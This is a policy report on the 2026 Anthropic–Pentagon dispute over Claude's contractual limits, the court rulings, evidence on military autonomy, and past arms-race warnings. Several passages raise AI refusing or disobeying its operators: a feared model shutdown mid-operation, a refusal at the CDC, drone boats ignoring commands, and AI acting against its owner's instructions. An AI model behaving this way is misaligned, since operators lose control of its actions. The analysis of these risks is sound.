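Judge Rita Lin recounted the history of the Anthropic dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave these agencies looser terms than it gave commercial customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning killing without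 human oversight. These limits were only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei to agree by 5 p.m. on February 27. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

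Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated it a risk under two laws. On March 4 Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and writing that "we are very close here".

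### What each side argued

Hegseth argued mainly that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael added that Claude might be unreliable because the company could try to disable it or change its behavior during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to go beyond the limits.

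Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he argued that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" and that lawmakers hadn't written existing laws with such tools in mind.

The race with China matters little to either of the Pentagon's arguments. An elected government's right to decide how its army fights would be just as strong if China had no AI at all. The surveillance limit hardly affects a foreign war, except perhaps in the search for foreign agents at home. The claim that limits give rivals an advantage does apply to autonomous killing, but Anthropic set that limit because it thought Claude would do the job badly. If Amodei is right, the armed forces lose nothing they would want, but they could lose a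 good deal if he is wrong, or if a later model becomes reliable and the clause stays in the contract.

Michael's point about phone calls is the most serious military objection, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's executives. An Anthropic spokesperson told NBC News that every version of its proposed terms would have allowed missile defense. But nobody can list every emergency in a contract, so the Pentagon had reason to want its own officers to decide.

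### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law sends challenges to a different place.

| | Defense procurement law (2010) | Federal supply chain law (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
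| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that no evidence supported the fear of sabotage. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

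The appeals court applied the broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also took up Hegseth's military argument, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

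That is a possibility, but nobody in either case described an operation in which it happened. The one documented refusal in Lin's account occurred at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Katsas's point about updates applies to any supplier the Pentagon might choose, because every AI developer shapes its next model through training. If the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days, it accepts that dependence. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

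### The replacements and where the case stands

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but its published terms barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That protection depends on policies such as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, while Anthropic's clause would have held even if the policy changed. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff. xAI also accepted the Pentagon's standard, and Google agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information.

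Replacing Claude took longer than signing the contracts. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. In mid-September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On that schedule the switch would take about seven months, roughly as long as the American lead over China. The armed forces didn't lose seven months of progress, because they could keep using Claude in the meantime. But the ban did make them spend time and staff replacing a model that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

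The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request later that month, according to Vincent. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

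Some agencies kept working with Anthropic despite the designation. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model in April, a few weeks after the designation was made.

### Where speed has mattered in combat

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that autonomy wins engagements. Most small attack drones there need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often cuts it in the last few hundred meters. Developers responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and guides the drone to it after the signal fails. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The figures come from users' and developers' observations rather than a controlled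 test, but even half that improvement would be a large advantage.

An American drone with this software would comply with Directive 3000.09 without senior review, because a person chose the target. A rule requiring human judgment therefore doesn't forbid the largest gain anyone has documented in Ukraine. The rule would matter if jamming cut the link before the pilot had seen a target, as might happen in a war over Taiwan, where drones would fly long distances over water. A side whose drones could search for ships on their own would then have an advantage over one whose drones had to turn back. The directive allows such weapons after review, so the disadvantage would come from the delay for testing and approval.

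During the 2026 war with Iran, the American military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools but insisted that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Press reports named Claude among the tools. If those reports were right, American forces used the model in the war while Anthropic's two prohibitions were in the contract. No official has publicly identified a strike that the prohibitions prevented or delayed, though such a case might well be secret.

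### When automation hit its own side

The clearest example of the danger of unreliable automation is the Patriot, an American air-defense missile system. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. An American F-16 pilot later fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him. On April 2, Patriots shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

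British investigators blamed the Tornado's loss on factors including the software's broad criteria for recognizing a missile, gaps in the Patriot crew's training, and the possible failure of the jet's identification signal. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for years, counted 11 engagements by American batteries, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

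Part of the trouble was that even an extremely accurate system can endanger its own side when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. The board counted about 41,000 allied flights and only nine enemy missile attacks. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

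The same batteries also shot down Iraqi missiles, and a crew that checked every warning slowly might have let one through. The Patriot's record is therefore a reason to test with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft and train crews to question the system's warnings, not to remove automation from missile defense. Directive 3000.09 calls for both measures in some form.

More recent systems have problems too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had stopped obeying commands during a Navy exercise, and that sailors had warned of possible deaths. It also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using one of the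 company's attack drones because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. That is a reasonable answer for an exercise, where a fault does little harm, but it is less reassuring about the drones in Ukraine, where soldiers found the faults during a war.

Much of the evidence that would settle the argument is classified or has never been collected. The public doesn't know how much Claude contributed in Venezuela or Iran, how often Maven's current version misidentifies targets, or how reliable Chinese and Russian autonomous weapons are. Hegseth's January memorandum has a classified annex. No public experiment has compared units working under human-approval rules with units working without them, so neither side can quantify how much those rules reduce military effectiveness.

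### The talks in Geneva

The main attraction of an international agreement is that limits binding every army wouldn't give any of them an advantage. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

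The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both governments have long argued that existing laws of war cover these weapons. The forum decides by consensus, so either could block a treaty. A year earlier, both had voted against a General Assembly resolution, supported by most countries, that encouraged the negotiations. The United States, which warns most about adversaries who won't accept limits, has therefore helped keep those limits voluntary.

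China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it favored banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an army is likely to build. For instance, the definition requires that the weapon be impossible to switch off. American officials have reason to doubt that China would accept a strict rule, but negotiators haven't yet tested this by proposing one.

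Even a sincere agreement would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and an army could change the setting with a software update. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify that promise either, but neither leader has much to gain from breaking it. A promise to keep people in charge of drones would be harder to trust, because when jamming cuts drones off from their operators, the side that broke the promise might win.

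## How have earlier warnings of falling behind turned out?

Three earlier American warnings about falling behind a rival had different outcomes. The missile gap that Americans feared in the late 1950s didn't exist. Software companies that opposed encryption controls in the 1990s were largely right. The Soviet Union did cheat after the United States gave up biological weapons, and people still disagree about whether that harmed Americans.

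### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On November 7 a panel of executives and scientists sent President Eisenhower a top-secret study of how to defend the United States, usually called the Gaither report after H. Rowan Gaither, the panel's first leader.

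Gaither's Security Resources Panel warned in its *Report to the President* (1957) that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The panel wanted a first force of 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and protecting civilians another $25 billion, when the whole defense budget was $38 billion a year. The panel also complained, much as Trae Stephens of Anduril did in 2022, that the Pentagon couldn't shift resources as quickly as its rival. But it admitted having "too few solid facts" about Soviet abilities, and urged the government to take some risks to get better intelligence.

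Several people who spread the warning had something to gain. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, took Thomas Lanphier to a meeting with CIA director Allen Dulles to dispute the agency's missile figures, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Lanphier, once Symington's assistant, was by then a vice president at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Time reported that Eisenhower privately suspected missile makers of stirring up demand for their products. One Air Force proposal for closing the missile gap would have added 200 Atlas missiles at a cost of about $2.5 billion over four years, according to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*.

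John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and his 1960 presidential race, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He may well have believed the gap was real. When Dulles briefed him in July 1960, Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

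The official estimates of Soviet missile numbers were also far too high. Analysts couldn't see most of the places where the Soviets might put missiles, so they worked out how many Soviet planners would need and inferred from that how many they meant to build. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) acknowledged that the results depended heavily on the analysts' assumptions. In April 1960, seven months before the election, a group of intelligence officers concluded that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range. That contradicted the official estimate, but the agencies kept studying the question for another year and a half.

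In September 1961, relying mostly on satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, a "sharp downward revision", according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares forecasts with later evidence. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop's figures come from *The Growing Missile Gap*.

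| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | 50 | 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Later evidence | 4, plus any at the test range | 105 to 120 |

The figure of four comes from Weapons and Warfare, a history site that also quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's later admission that these missiles were only a "symbolic counterthreat". The 1963 count is an American estimate for October of that year, from documents published by the Office of the Historian.

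The Air Force, which would operate most of America's ICBMs, consistently gave the highest official forecasts of the Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest in 1960. Each service's forecast suited its budget interests, and the low one was closer to the truth. Once analysts could count launch sites, they predicted the size of the Soviet force two years ahead quite well.

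According to the same 1961 estimate, the Soviets did have 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. Those who warned of a missile gap were right that the Soviet Union was dangerous but wrong about who was ahead in ICBMs. Their error influenced an election and, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), set patterns in the arms race that outlived the Cold War.

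### Encryption export controls in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so companies needed a State Department license to export most products that used it. Mass-market software could avoid that process if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. The public keys used to exchange those secret keys work differently and have to be much longer, so their limit was 512 bits.

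A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate also took eight days, using a single $83,000 computer that could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years.

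Software companies, which had sales at stake, argued that foreign customers would buy better encryption from foreign rivals. Their estimates of the damage varied widely. One trade group cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993, while another group estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. A National Research Council committee advising Congress concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that it couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

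The committee didn't find that foreign rivals had taken over the market. Few rivals offered encryption built into ordinary software, and those that sold separate security products often made poor ones. One foreign program allowed single-character passwords. The controls had also slowed the spread of encryption abroad, which was part of what intelligence officials wanted.

But the controls had weakened American products at home, where they didn't legally apply, because companies preferred to make one version for everybody. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in American shops, but most people downloaded the weaker one, which foreigners could also get. Microsoft shipped an edition of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and customers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace that part themselves.

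The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. It warned that foreign competitors might otherwise fill the gap, according to Tech Monitor. The Clinton administration was slow to agree. In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore made looser controls conditional on "key escrow", under which users would leave copies of their keys with a trusted third party, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*. In 1998 the United States and its partners agreed to lift controls on 56-bit products. By January 2000 companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

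The weak ciphers remained supported after the rules ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, it lists the encryption methods it supports. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting the connection rewrites that list to request the old export-grade encryption. Many servers still supported it, and some browsers accepted the weak key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read the traffic. More than a third of sites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

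Two similar attacks, Logjam and DROWN, followed within a year. In her slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, the cryptographer Nadia Heninger estimates that FREAK affected 10 percent of popular sites, Logjam 8 percent and DROWN 25 percent. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) blames the export rules for making internet protocols harmful even to people who use modern encryption. Website operators share the blame, since they had 15 years to switch off the old encryption options.

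The companies were right that the controls did harm, but nobody can confirm the harm they talked about most, which was losing the market to foreign rivals. Those rivals hadn't taken the market by 1996, and the government relaxed the rules before anyone could find out whether they would. The benefit of the controls is equally hard to judge, because only the intelligence agencies know what they learned from the messages they could still read.

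### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep an offensive capability in case an enemy used such weapons first. The Army also stood to lose laboratories and factories it had spent decades building, but the Joint Chiefs' worry about the Soviet Union was reasonable. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet program, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in 1972, had no inspections.

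The Soviet government then secretly expanded its program. From about 1973 it built a network of institutes and factories, much of it under a civilian organization called Biopreparat, that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed him to the West in 1992, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the program had continued. Alibek later ran an American biodefense company, so he too could profit from alarm, but Pasechnik had already given much the same account.

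People who think the United States lost by its restraint can point to a real imbalance. For almost 20 years, the Soviet Union prepared plague, smallpox and anthrax for use in war, while the United States had no matching weapon and no clear idea of what it faced. Alibek said that some of the agents were meant for missiles aimed at American cities. If the Soviets had used them, American doctors and soldiers would have been badly unprepared. The Soviets could also cite the treaty as political cover while breaking it.

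The opposing argument is that biological weapons were worth little to the United States. They acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the army that used them. Nixon thought he would never use them, and that nuclear weapons would deter others from doing so. Susan Wright, a historian of science, suggests that the decision was partly a compromise in which the government gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept the option to use herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons were cheap enough for poor countries, so a rich country with nuclear weapons had good reason not to advertise them. Nixon's decision also still allowed vaccines and better intelligence, which would have protected people from smallpox when an American arsenal would not.

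The Soviets might have expanded their program even if the Americans had kept theirs, since the Soviet program dated from the 1920s. American deception may even have encouraged them. Around the time Soviet leaders were planning the expansion, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working as a double agent, passed Moscow false reports that the United States had secretly kept its own program. If Soviet leaders believed him, they thought they were matching a rival that had already cheated.

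The United States probably lost little on balance. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against it, though that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the danger lay in a war that never happened. The concession claim depends on a rival not following similar rules. The Soviets didn't follow them, but the claim still mostly failed because breaking the rules brought them little they could use.

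### What separated the sound warnings from the unsound

In these cases, a speaker's financial interest is a poor guide to whether a warning was accurate. Convair and the software companies both stood to make money if people believed their warnings, but only the software companies were largely right. The Army and Navy stood to benefit from low estimates of the Soviet missile force, and their estimates were more accurate than the Air Force's.

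Earlier warnings were easier to judge when the claims behind them could be measured independently. Warnings about the missile gap lost their force once analysts could photograph the launch sites. Anyone with enough computers could test whether a 40-bit encryption key was safe, and an undergraduate did. The software companies' claim about lost sales was their least reliable and the hardest to measure. No independent measurements existed in the biological weapons case, so suspicions that turned out to be correct had no more evidence behind them in the 1970s than the missile gap had in 1959.

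It also matters whether the rival can get the restricted technology elsewhere. Encryption methods were public, programmers around the world could write them into software, and a copy fitted on a floppy disk. Export controls could delay ordinary foreign customers, but a major power could make its own encryption. The Soviets could also grow anthrax without American help, but Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons wasn't a mistake for that reason, because the United States could deter an attack without having them.

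Three cases picked because they differ can't show how often such warnings are right. Choosing other cases could change the result, and historians remember dramatic warnings better than dull ones, whether or not the dull ones came true. Even if one of three randomly chosen warnings had proved sound, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of sound warnings would run from about 1 percent to 91 percent. A reliable estimate would need a list of all the warnings from some period, including the forgotten ones, and a rule fixed in advance for deciding which came true.

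### Where AI differs

AI doesn't fit any of these cases neatly. Published model weights resemble the encryption software of the 1990s, a comparison Reason makes. Advanced chips are more like encryption hardware, which the 1996 committee thought governments could control much like ordinary weapons.

Anyone can test a Chinese AI model on the day it comes out, and in that respect AI is easier to measure than Soviet missiles were. Estimates of the American lead therefore differ by months, while forecasts of Soviet missiles for 1961 differed by a factor of 20. But satellites cannot photograph an unreleased model, and outsiders know little about how either army uses the models it has. The evidence on those subjects is closer to what Americans had about Soviet germ warfare.

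A country would also lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up anthrax, because AI is useful to almost everyone, in peace as well as war. That makes restraint harder to sustain and cheating more rewarding for a rival. But AI can also harm the country that develops it, as anthrax did in Sverdlovsk, and unlike an encryption program, it may do so by acting against its owner's instructions.

The biggest difference between these earlier warnings and those about AI may be timing. American intelligence took nearly four years after the Gaither report to establish that there was no missile gap, and almost 20 years to learn how large the Soviet biological weapons program was. The American lead in AI is measured in months, so officials may have to decide whether to believe a warning long before anyone can check it.
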